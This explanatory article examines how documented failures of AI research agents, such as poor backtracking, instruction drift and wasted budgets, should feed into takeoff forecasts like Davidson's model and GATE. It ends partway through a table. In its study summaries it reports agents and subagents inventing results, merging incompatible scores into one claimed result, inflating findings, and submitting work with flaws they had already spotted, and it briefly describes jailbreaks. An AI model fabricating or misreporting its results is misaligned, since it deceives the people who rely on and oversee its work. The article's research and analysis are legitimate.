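# How the observed failures of AI research agents should enter forecasts of AI takeoff

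## What a takeoff forecast computes

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating parts of AI research to far exceeding humans. Estimates of how long it will last range from a few months to a few decades. Most of the quantitative estimates start from the idea that AI can do part of the work of AI research, so each generation of models may help produce the next one sooner. The systems that would do this work are research agents, which are AI models that work in a loop with tools to plan, write code, run experiments and write up the results with little human help. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and subagents (further model instances that take on part of the job).

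These agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expected them to reach roughly this level by the end of the year. Yet when Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, the agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors flatly rejected both results. The causes included poor backtracking (giving up an approach and returning to an earlier choice) and instruction drift (growing neglect of explicit instructions over a long run). For a forecaster who accepts both findings, whether the rejections should change the predicted date of takeoff, and by how much, depends on what goes into calculating that date.

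### From compute to capability and back

A compute-centric model derives AI capability from computing power. The calculation begins with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Better algorithms need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability. The model represents this as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach that level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. The comparison is based on how well the models predict text.

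Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses four times as many operations and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold. The model then estimates capability from effective compute. In the paper introducing its *GATE* model (2025), Epoch AI defends this step with scaling laws, the finding that simple functions of compute predict the performance of AI systems remarkably well. The step is still a strong simplification, because it puts every kind of algorithmic progress on one scale.

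Capability then feeds back into research. Research effort combines human researchers, AI labour, and experiment compute, which is the computing power used to try out ideas rather than for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiment compute took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. More capable models add to the AI labour, which increases research effort. The extra effort improves the algorithms, and better algorithms raise the effective compute of the next training run.

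How much improvement a given amount of effort produces is the job of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which stands for the stock of ideas already found; dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it; and L is research effort. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input with the others held fixed. So λ is the percentage by which new ideas increase when research effort rises by 1%, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent on A combines two opposing effects, because earlier discoveries make some later ones easier but also use up the easy ones. With a constant staff, A would grow exponentially at a steady rate if β were zero, but its percentage growth slows over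 time when β is positive. Economists call this diminishing returns and have found it in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Tom Davidson estimated in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that each doubling of cumulative spending on AI software research had produced about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. With λ set to 1, that corresponds to a β of 0.8. Suppose that 100 researchers double efficiency in one year. Without new hires, they would need about 1.74 years for the second doubling and about three years for the third. Keeping to one doubling a year would require 174 researchers for the second and 303 for the third.

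Better models can supply some of that extra effort. If the first doubling yields AI labour worth 74 additional researchers, the second doubling also takes a year, without any hiring. If the AI labour is worth more than that each time, progress speeds up without any growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. The observed failures of agents would make it less likely by lowering the research value of AI labour.

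### Davidson's model

Davidson built the first detailed forecast of this kind, the Full Takeoff Model. He defined takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He focused less on what would happen after full automation, but guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year.

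The method resembles a travel-time problem in which the distance is the increase in effective compute between the 20% system and the 100% system. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He had only indirect evidence. The jump in ability from GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3 suggested about five orders of magnitude, while a comparison of brain size with intelligence in humans and animals suggested about two.

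The speed is the rate at which the effective compute of the largest training run grows. Davidson estimated that with rising human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude would take eight years. When he modeled investment more carefully and added bottlenecks, the estimate rose to about twelve years. It fell to about five when he also let AI do part of the research. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median was 2.9 years, with a tenth percentile of 0.8 and a ninetieth of 12.5.

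So the feedback from automation more than halved the length of takeoff, and that feedback depends entirely on the share of tasks that AI performs. When AI takes over half of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each. If AI only keeps pace on its own tasks, output doubles. AI labour can expand much further, but the tasks that humans still do then limit total output. How much they limit it depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Under Davidson's best guess, the limits are as follows.

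| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only keeps pace with humans | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | about 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

These are immediate gains, which diminishing returns reduce as the easier discoveries run out. For software research, the model also gives a fixed role to experiment compute, which neither humans nor AI can replace, so even unlimited AI labour would reach a limit.

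The forecast depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train fully capable AI with the algorithms of 2020, so later discoveries only reduce the amount needed. The second is that capability improves smoothly with research effort. Someone who believes that a missing ability requires a new kind of algorithm would reject the first assumption, and adjusting the growth rates would not answer that objection.

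### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE, released in March 2025, puts the same mechanism inside a model of the world economy. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises economic output, and part of that output is reinvested. The model uses the Jones equation for both chips and algorithms, but slows progress in each as it approaches its theoretical maximum.

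In Epoch AI's default settings, automation stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches roughly 10^30.5 FLOP, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase automates about another sixth of the tasks that remained at the outset. Full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure that comes from comparisons with the brain and with evolution. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Extra compute at run time can replace some training compute, with two orders of magnitude at run time counting as one in training, up to a bonus of two and a half orders.

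Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reported the model's first results. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated world economy could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, economic growth ran at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, and investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these results as precise predictions. The warning is justified because, at the default settings, the simulated economy immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development, which no real economy has come close to doing. The model has over forty parameters, and its outputs depend on all of them.

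### How the dates moved

Davidson's median year for AI able to do essentially all cognitive work was 2043. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Bio Anchors*, implied 2053 under the same assumptions about how much compute such a system needs, so the ten-year difference came from the structure of Davidson's model. Davidson attributed about six of those years to less capable AI speeding up technical progress and economic growth.

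Davidson deliberately chose a cautious figure for algorithmic progress, a doubling of efficiency every 2.5 years, and noted that a bolder one would bring the date forward by two to five years. Cunningham and colleagues have since collected much higher estimates. One widely used figure is a threefold gain each year, or a doubling in under eight months. Estimates that cover more than the first phase of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although the data since 2024 are thin. Multiplying the threefold gain by the growth in training compute gives slightly more than one order of magnitude of effective compute a year. At that pace, Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude closes in about three and a half years, even without any research by AI, compared with eight years in his simple calculation.

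With newer figures for compute and algorithms, the Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE reaches full automation in 2034 at its median settings. Davidson's date changed so much because two growth rates turned out higher than he had assumed. Observations of how well or badly agents do research played no part, since his model has no input that takes them directly.

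### Where a failure could enter

The research side of Davidson's model has variables for the share of tasks that AI can perform at a given level of effective compute, the amount of AI labour, how far one task can substitute for another, the supply of experiment compute, and the returns to research effort. Neither model has a variable for backtracking or drift, so anything that Kirgis and colleagues observed affects the forecast only if it changes one of the variables listed here.

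A forecast depends on which variable a failure is taken to affect. If an agent spends days refining an approach that cannot work, the log of that run supports two readings. One forecaster might decide that knowing when to give up is a research task AI cannot yet do. The share of automated tasks is then smaller, and the limited time humans have for that task limits what further AI labour can achieve. Another forecaster might decide that the agent would eventually succeed but wastes effort on the way. The share then stays the same, but each discovery takes more AI labour and experiment compute, which a company could partly offset by running more agents.

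GATE has less room for these failures. It orders all tasks from easy to hard and assumes that a system able to do one task can also do every easier one. Agents that complete a week of engineering but fail to notice that the result doesn't answer any question fit this ordering badly, unless judgment is harder than coding. GATE also measures research effort in money, without separating human from AI labour. For users who expect human researchers to remain a constraint, the *GATE* paper suggests lowering the exponent on research investment, but that single number would have to represent every weakness an agent has.

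The more recent model by Cunningham and colleagues addresses AI's weaknesses in research more directly. They mention a "lack of taste" as one reason why a shortage of human labour might hold back algorithmic progress. They treat reports of such weaknesses as a qualitative indication of one elasticity, the response of research effort to AI capability, but do not convert the reports into a value for it. Among the gaps in the data, they list that it "remains unclear how to describe AI's weaknesses" relative to human researchers.

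## How research agents fail when given a whole project

Kirgis and colleagues tried to describe those weaknesses by giving agents complete research projects and then studying the logs for more than a hundred hours. Most earlier tests used verifiable tasks, which a program can score, such as lowering a model's training loss. In an open-ended task, the agent must also decide what counts as progress and when it has made any.

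Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to blind peer review. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news report, the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system, and one scored highly enough for acceptance. Sayash Kapoor, who led the new work with Arvind Narayanan at Princeton, considers peer review an unreliable measure of quality, especially in AI, where submissions have overwhelmed the reviewers.

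The group calls its method a shadow evaluation. Each question comes from a paper that is not yet published, so the agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, grade the result.

### Two questions and six days

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference. The Personas paper is about stable patterns of behaviour in language models. The agent had to find out whether such a pattern, or persona, breaks down into separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). It also had to check whether the traits were independent and whether they affected some behaviour the agent had not trained for.

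The TabPFN paper is named after a model that makes predictions about tabular data from labelled examples, without retraining. The model loses accuracy without warning when new data stop resembling the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell substantially but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this kind of model, so that the same idea would fail or do worse on an ordinary classifier.

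The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought sufficient. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each agent had a virtual machine, rented graphics processors (GPUs), several AI reviewing tools and $3,000 in credit for model calls. It could check its spending and remaining time at any point.

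The agents originally had 120 hours. They handed in drafts that their own reviewer subagents rated "weak reject", and the researchers gave them another 24 hours, for a total of six days. Humans also intervened to repair a fault in OpenClaw that kept crashing sessions and to ask for more readable rewrites. Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too soon, so the researchers blocked any writing of the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that the agents had explored enough.

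### Two rejections and some good engineering

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the Personas agent's paper a 2 ("reject") on the conference's six-point scale, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN agent's paper a 1 ("strong reject").

The Personas agent studied five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. Africa pointed out that if a model trains on text full of such words, counting them afterwards may exaggerate how much control the method gives. He saw no principled reason for choosing those five traits. He also thought the main result undermined the case for changing the model's weights, since this worked no better than the existing method of steering its internal activations when the two had equal capacity.

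The TabPFN agent tried several of the model's internal signals, found none that worked well, and concluded that no internal signal could beat methods that ignore the model's internals. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent then offered a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions and beat two established detectors on artificial data. But Nguyen recognised the method from earlier publications, and the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data, where guessing would score 0.5.

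The agents had far less trouble with the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, used hundreds of GPU hours, and obtained outside reviews through a browser and an email account. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The OpenClaw fault was the only technical obstacle that needed a human. Africa and Nguyen also both found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to the ideas their own teams had started with.

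Kirgis and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, which in this setting would mean hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper more attractive, and found no significant case. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before submission. When a replication seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, which would have made a more interesting paper, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

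This fits the group's earlier experience with a project that had a clear end point. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that built an iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It made two errors, one of which required human intervention. So an inability to build and run things can't explain the two rejections.

### Five failures in the logs

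**Judgment about the bar for good research.** An agent with poor judgment here does not recognise how much data and which comparisons a convincing result requires, or which objections are fatal. This was clearest in the agents' choice of data. The Personas agent relied on small collections of text that it had written or generated itself. The TabPFN agent altered real tables artificially, and used data with real changes only in its last set of experiments.

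The same weakness affected which ideas the agents kept. They began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on too little data and dropped it when the test went badly. A good idea will often fail a test that weak. The agents then moved on to less ambitious ideas and ended up with the least interesting one. A small success could also end the search. The Personas agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but the first gave some basic positive results, so it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

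**Uncreative response to setbacks.** The agent knows that a result is too weak but finds no new way to attack the problem, such as reframing the question, redesigning the experiment or building a stronger test of the same hypothesis. The Personas agent set out to show that adjusting a trait changes behaviour outside its training. When an early test found no effect, it gave up the claim and used its compute to confirm the negative finding in more models. Africa noticed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and claiming less.

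**The agents backtracked on single experiments but never on a whole project.** They reran or extended an experiment when its result looked doubtful. Backtracking doesn't require a new idea, since a researcher can see that an approach is going nowhere without having a better one. The TabPFN agent considered six distinct approaches and rejected them all within the first fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that the detector it had been asked for could not exist, and never revised that position. It could have given the question to a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts, but it rarely used subagents to start again, though it routinely used them for other work.

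**The agents used their time and budget poorly**, which Kirgis and colleagues call a lack of context awareness. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its credit for model calls, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents had checked their budgets often, so they had the information they needed. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and don't recognise that an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. This failure is separate from poor backtracking, because an agent could spend its whole budget on a failing approach, or restart promptly and still stop too early.

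**Instruction drift** is the easiest of the five failures to verify, because the instructions are written down and following them takes no research judgment. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS rejects papers over its nine-page limit without review. Both abstracts were also too long. Each agent had one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available to it, but only one agent used its credit. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction, in which the scaffold condenses the earlier part of a long run to make room for more and loses details.

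### One failure or several

The categories overlap. For example, the Personas agent's five hours of exploration are evidence of poor judgment and also broke an explicit rule. The study's coauthors disagree about how many separate weaknesses explain the listed failures. Some see a lack of creativity, some see faulty reasoning, and others see epistemic lock-in, in which an agent settles on a view early and doesn't reconsider it in light of later evidence. Kirgis and colleagues chose the label "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task demanded without specifying why the agents failed.

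Lock-in could explain many of the failures listed. An agent that has settled on a hypothesis will accept weak evidence, respond to criticism by adding caveats, and see no reason to start again. It might also leave money unspent because it thinks it has nothing left to find out. Lock-in explains instruction drift less well, since exceeding a page limit has nothing to do with what the agent believes about its hypothesis.

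A forecaster who enters separate penalties for failures of judgment, creativity and backtracking will count the same damage three times if lock-in causes all of them. The forecaster would also wait for several improvements when one might be enough. Restarting with a fresh agent could help to tell the explanations apart. If lock-in is the cause, an agent without the history should try other approaches, whereas an agent that lacks ideas should run out of them again. The two agents hardly ever tried this, so we can't tell from their logs which explanation is right.

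### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

To test whether the failures were specific to one model or scaffold, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold, using a setting that coordinates several agents. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, another instance of the model reviewed the paper and the scaffold set the agent to work again.

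Much of the outcome was the same. The experiments were too small to support firm conclusions, the paper contributed nothing new, and the agent reported a negative finding. Some figures had formatting errors, and the paper had no appendices. The agent did better in one respect, which was that it found and used a dataset containing a real change.

GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours still available, whereas Opus 4.8 had stopped with more than half its credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution, and had a few hundred dollars left for writing. "Poor use of budget" therefore covers both waste and underuse, which would have different effects on the cost of a discovery.

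Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They promised further runs with better models and scaffolds. Huxiu reports that the team was still improving its scaffold and testing in August 2026. Some other experts thought the scaffold had too few guardrails and that a stricter one would solve part of the problem.

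Before releasing a newer model, Claude Opus 5, its developer Anthropic judged the model's AI research abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, but "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. This judgment concerns whole jobs, so it doesn't show which of the five failures Opus 5 still has.

### How much two papers can show

The sample is very small, with only five runs, including two pilots, on two questions, all with similar instructions from one team. The failures recurred in every run, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but other kinds of AI research may demand less creativity. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-specified objectives.

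Both graders coauthored the study, had written competing papers, and knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading. In a side comment that he would have left out of a formal review, Africa wrote that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", which is the kind of preference that blind review is meant to exclude. Still, several of the objections don't depend on preference, such as the objection that a few failed signals do not prove that all signals fail.

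Some members of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They acknowledge that this could affect the study's design and their reading of the logs. Deciding that an event in a log is a "failure of judgment" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The team recruited coauthors who disagreed with them and released the logs, reviews and code so others can check their work.

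The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result rather than backtrack. This requirement was probably at most part of the cause, since the agent gave up on its approaches within fourteen hours and had days left to look for others.

The study also has no human comparison. The original authors worked on their papers for much longer and used far more GPU time, so nobody knows what score a skilled researcher would have earned in six days. Kirgis and colleagues respond that the agents left resources unused and that the graders criticised the quality of the experiments, not their number. This makes it less likely that more time would have helped. But takeoff models need an estimate of the value of AI labour relative to human labour, and scores of 1 or 2 out of 6 can't provide one without a human score for comparison.

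### Four attempts with older models

Two studies from early 2026 independently described similar problems. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Six agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as planning and evaluation, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three attempts failed and one led to a published paper.

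They list six failure modes:

- Bias toward training data is a habit of falling back on tools that were common in the training data. In a project on the card game Hanabi, the agent kept returning to a software library that nobody maintains any more. Even after it had instructions to use another, it blamed unrelated errors on the replacement and switched back.
- Implementation drift is the replacement of a difficult design by an easier one. One project was supposed to test a new planning method. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so the agent substituted a standard algorithm.
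- Memory and context degradation sets in as a project grows. When it came to writing, the agent consulted recent files and forgot the original idea, and the paper read like a list of experiments.
- Overexcitement means declaring success when the results show failure. Drafts described ordinary findings as "seminal contributions".
- Insufficient domain intelligence is a lack of the practical knowledge that researchers rarely write down. One agent went on to test its hypothesis although its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on, performed 95% below the published level.
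- Weak scientific taste is a failure to notice flaws in the design of an experiment. One test was so easy that the new method and the baseline both scored almost perfectly, so it could not tell them apart.

The successful attempt began as a method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The method assumed that a model in conflict with its training would give inconsistent answers. The detector missed most of the attacks, and the agent in charge of revisions changed the paper's topic to why the detector had failed. The reason was that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, and the detector counted this consistency as a sign of safety. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper.

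The TabPFN agent also turned a failed project into a negative result, and it received a 1. Doing this is not in itself a research failure. The jailbreak paper identified a mechanism and measured how often it occurred in two model families, whereas the TabPFN paper drew a general conclusion from a handful of attempts. The venues also differed greatly, and the human reviewer at Agents4Science rated the jailbreak paper only a borderline accept.

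The four attempts offer little evidence about backtracking. Trehan and Chopra usually ended a failing experiment themselves before the revision agent could respond. They also chose the jailbreak idea because it looked feasible, after harder ideas had failed. Their list shows that these failures happen but not how often, because they ran each idea only once and made no systematic counts.

### Fifteen runs with a fixed score

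*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) measures how agents perform on projects built from five papers that won distinctions at AI conferences in 2025. Each project kept the paper's data, baselines and scoring code but left out its new method. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the strongest baseline. It could run the scoring code itself, so it never had to guess what counted as progress.

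An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 made three attempts at each of the five tasks, with 12 hours and $10 of model calls per attempt. It beat the baseline in 1 of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the subtasks. In the successful run, it developed a new method for explaining predictions about time series, which outscored the original paper's method by about 7% on average across two measures. During that run, the agent kept track of its results and changed one thing at a time.

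More resources did not make such runs more common. Performance usually levelled off after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agents spent the extra time mostly on retries. Agents were also bad at telling whether their experiments were running. One cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes because the logs were empty. Another noticed in the evening that a log had not changed since 12:57, decided the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed.

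In a further test, the researchers told the agent the core idea of the missing method, but its runs still fell short of the baselines. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent described the idea correctly, but the component meant to generate training data never produced any. The agent scored 71, compared with about 4,100 for the original method. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution limited the agent more than ideas did, although they had only one run with the hint per task.

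### Where the lists agree

The three studies use different names, and their categories match only roughly.

| Failure in the shadow evaluations | Closest in Trehan and Chopra | Closest in Garikaparthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment about the bar | Weak scientific taste; insufficient domain intelligence | Overconfidence in weak hypotheses; experiments that can't be compared |
| Uncreative response to setbacks | Implementation drift, in part | Tuning details when the approach itself needs changing |
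| No project-level backtracking | No clear match, as humans ended most failed attempts | Impatience and premature convergence |
| Poor use of time and budget | No separate category | Poor time and resource management |
| Instruction drift | Memory and context degradation; bias toward training data | Context-length limits |

All three studies report failures of judgment and loss of information over long runs, even though they used different models, scaffolds and graders. Two of the three also describe agents that keep patching the first workable approach. This happened in ResearchGym even though a program scored the work, so the lack of a clear measure of success can't be the whole explanation.

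The studies had different results on engineering. GPT-5 often failed to carry out a good idea given as a hint, while Opus 4.8 could carry out nearly everything but made poor choices about what to do. Progress between the models may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed.

The three studies also differ in how honestly the agents reported their results. Trehan and Chopra had to tone down inflated claims. In ResearchGym, a Claude Code agent combined the best scores from two incompatible versions of its method and presented them as one result, which the researchers threw out. The agents in the shadow evaluations instead hedged so heavily that Africa could hardly tell what they had found. A forecaster who assumed that research agents generally overstate their results would have been wrong about this study, the most recent of the three.

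ResearchGym also bears on the dispute over lock-in. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than twenty runs on one task, in which a model must learn new categories without forgetting old ones. Every run arrived at the same method under a different name, adding a small set of weights and penalizing changes to whatever had mattered earlier. Separate runs share no history, so an agent's attachment to its own earlier conclusions can't explain why they all chose the same method. The baseline code that every agent saw may have steered them toward it, and newer models may vary more. But if the pattern holds, many agents will try the same thing, so running more of them will make up for poor backtracking less than their number suggests. That duplication would mean a lower λ in the Jones equation.

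## What a described failure must supply before it can enter a model

Takeoff models already have a parameter for duplication among agents, but most other failures come only as descriptions, such as "the agent gave up on a good idea too early". To turn a description into a number, a forecaster needs to know how often the failure happens, how much value it destroys, whether anyone notices it, how much work it takes a human to repair, and how these factors change from one generation of models to the next.

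For a single generation, the expected loss per project is:

loss = f × [d × c + (1 − d) × V]

Here f is the probability that the failure occurs, V is the value it destroys if nobody notices, d is the probability that someone notices in time, and c is the time the repair takes. Suppose a project is worth 100 hours of a skilled researcher's time, and half of all projects suffer a failure that makes the result worthless. If nobody ever notices, the average loss is 50 hours. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these failures and each repair takes ten hours, the average loss is 9.5 hours, even though the same description of the failure fits both situations.

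### What the studies measure

Case studies provide little evidence of how often a failure occurs. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tried to measure this by running eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks from seven scientific fields. An AI judge then searched the logs, code and reports of all 800 runs for 45 patterns of failure. In 20% of runs the agent persisted with a dead-end approach, in 16% it gave up at the first difficulty, and in 8% it drifted away from the original goal. These rates may be too high, because the judge's instructions were to find 25 to 40 separate problems in an ordinary run, and a program rejected its analysis if it listed too few. Fei and colleagues are also less confident about patterns that depend on interpreting an agent's reasoning, which include persisting with dead ends and giving up early.

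Lost value is harder to observe, because most studies score the whole project and have no human result for comparison. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, solved this problem for software. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR reports AI approval rates as a percentage of that rate. A model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%. The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection, which links the lost value to particular kinds of failure.

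The shadow evaluations have no such baseline, and a rejected paper can still have some value. Africa rejected the Personas paper but saw significance in one finding, that a model could take on the style of misaligned answers without giving very harmful ones.

Agents often notice their own failures. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewer subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. But they listed serious and minor objections together, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. Since both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

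Noticing a flaw also doesn't help unless the agent acts on it. Fei and colleagues found that in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work and then delivered the work without fixing it. One agent reported that a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load beat a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent called this finding "uninterpretable" because the network had hardly learned anything, yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. In the formula, d should therefore include only failures that someone notices and acts on.

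Studies of research agents almost never report how much human time a repair takes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) does this for software, estimating how long a human would need to make each of an agent's 15 code changes usable. The average was 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for the changes that passed the tests, while the original work had taken about 1.3 hours. A change that passed the tests therefore saved about two thirds of the human time.

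A company would pay that cost for every change, but it pays for some repairs only once. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent sometimes declared a turn finished after submitting a job to the computing cluster, without waiting for the result. The researchers fixed this and several similar failures once each, by changing the agent's instructions or the software loop that ran it. Over thousands of later runs, such a repair adds almost nothing to the cost of each run. But when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to revise their scaffold after the pilot runs, it made broad changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the underlying problems.

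None of the studies of research agents tracks a failure across successive generations of one model family. Fei and colleagues compare eight models at one point in time. Claude Opus 4.8 invented results in 3 of its 100 runs and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max in 36, but the two models left known flaws uncorrected at similar rates, in 84 and 92 runs. Better models may therefore reduce some failures more than others, though a difference between two companies' models doesn't establish a trend. Measuring a trend with shadow evaluations will be difficult, because a question stops being a fair test once its paper is public. The Personas paper is already public, so a test of the next model needs a new question, which may be easier or harder.

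### How far two rejections should move a forecaster

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked for predictions from twelve collaborators who knew the details of the scaffold but not the two research questions. Their median probability that the agent would produce a paper its graders rated at least a weak accept was 30%. Two put it at 10% or less, five at 20–30%, four at 40–60%, and one at 95%. They gave a median probability of 60% that the agent would at least answer the question in a new and defensible way or impress the reviewer.

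If the agents had an independent 30% chance of success with each paper, the probability of two rejections would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so someone who held the median view has little reason to change it. The person who said 95% has much more reason to, because at that success rate two rejections would happen once in 400 attempts.

A forecaster unsure whom to believe could treat the twelve answers as equally likely, using 10% for the lowest group and the midpoint of each range for the others. The average success rate then falls from 37% before the result to 25% after it, mostly because the optimists' answers get less weight.

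Someone with no opinion could start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the mean estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so zero successes in two attempts gives 25%. The probability that the true rate lies below p is then 1 − (1 − p)³, which reaches 95% when p is about 63%. So the two rejections do not rule out an agent that would succeed more than half the time.

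The standard textbook method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives the absurd answer that the success rate is 0% with no margin of error. It calculates the margin from the variation in the results, and two identical results have none. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated evaluations with as few as three data points. Only Bayesian intervals, such as the one from the uniform prior, and Wilson intervals, which use an adjusted formula, were about as reliable as they should be at small sample sizes. For zero successes in two attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 66%.

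All these calculations assume independent attempts. The two runs shared a model and a scaffold, so one fault could have ruined both papers, and in that case the second rejection would add little evidence. Even if the attempts were independent, a forecaster starting from the uniform prior would need 28 rejections in a row to bring the upper bound below 10%.

### What the logs add

A count of rejections doesn't show whether an agent lacks good ideas or its software keeps crashing, but the logs can help. The fault in OpenClaw forced 14 session resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. If the resets had caused the failures, the TabPFN agent should have done clearly worse, but the two agents failed in the same ways.

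The logs also test predictions that the grades don't. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, and seven expected them to report results selectively. Kirgis and colleagues found neither. Ten of twelve correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't. A forecaster who had assumed a large penalty for engineering can therefore use the logs, but not the two low grades alone, to justify reducing it and looking for the loss in the choice and design of experiments.

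A six-day run contains many decisions, so two runs provide more than two observations of how an agent behaves. But the decisions within a run influence one another, and whoever reads the log has to judge which were mistakes, so logs are better evidence of how a failure happens than of how often it happens.

### Five routes into a forecast

After estimating the loss, the forecaster still has to use it to change some number in the model. There are five main ways to do this.

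| Effect of the failure | Number that changes | Evidence for this route |
|---|---|---|
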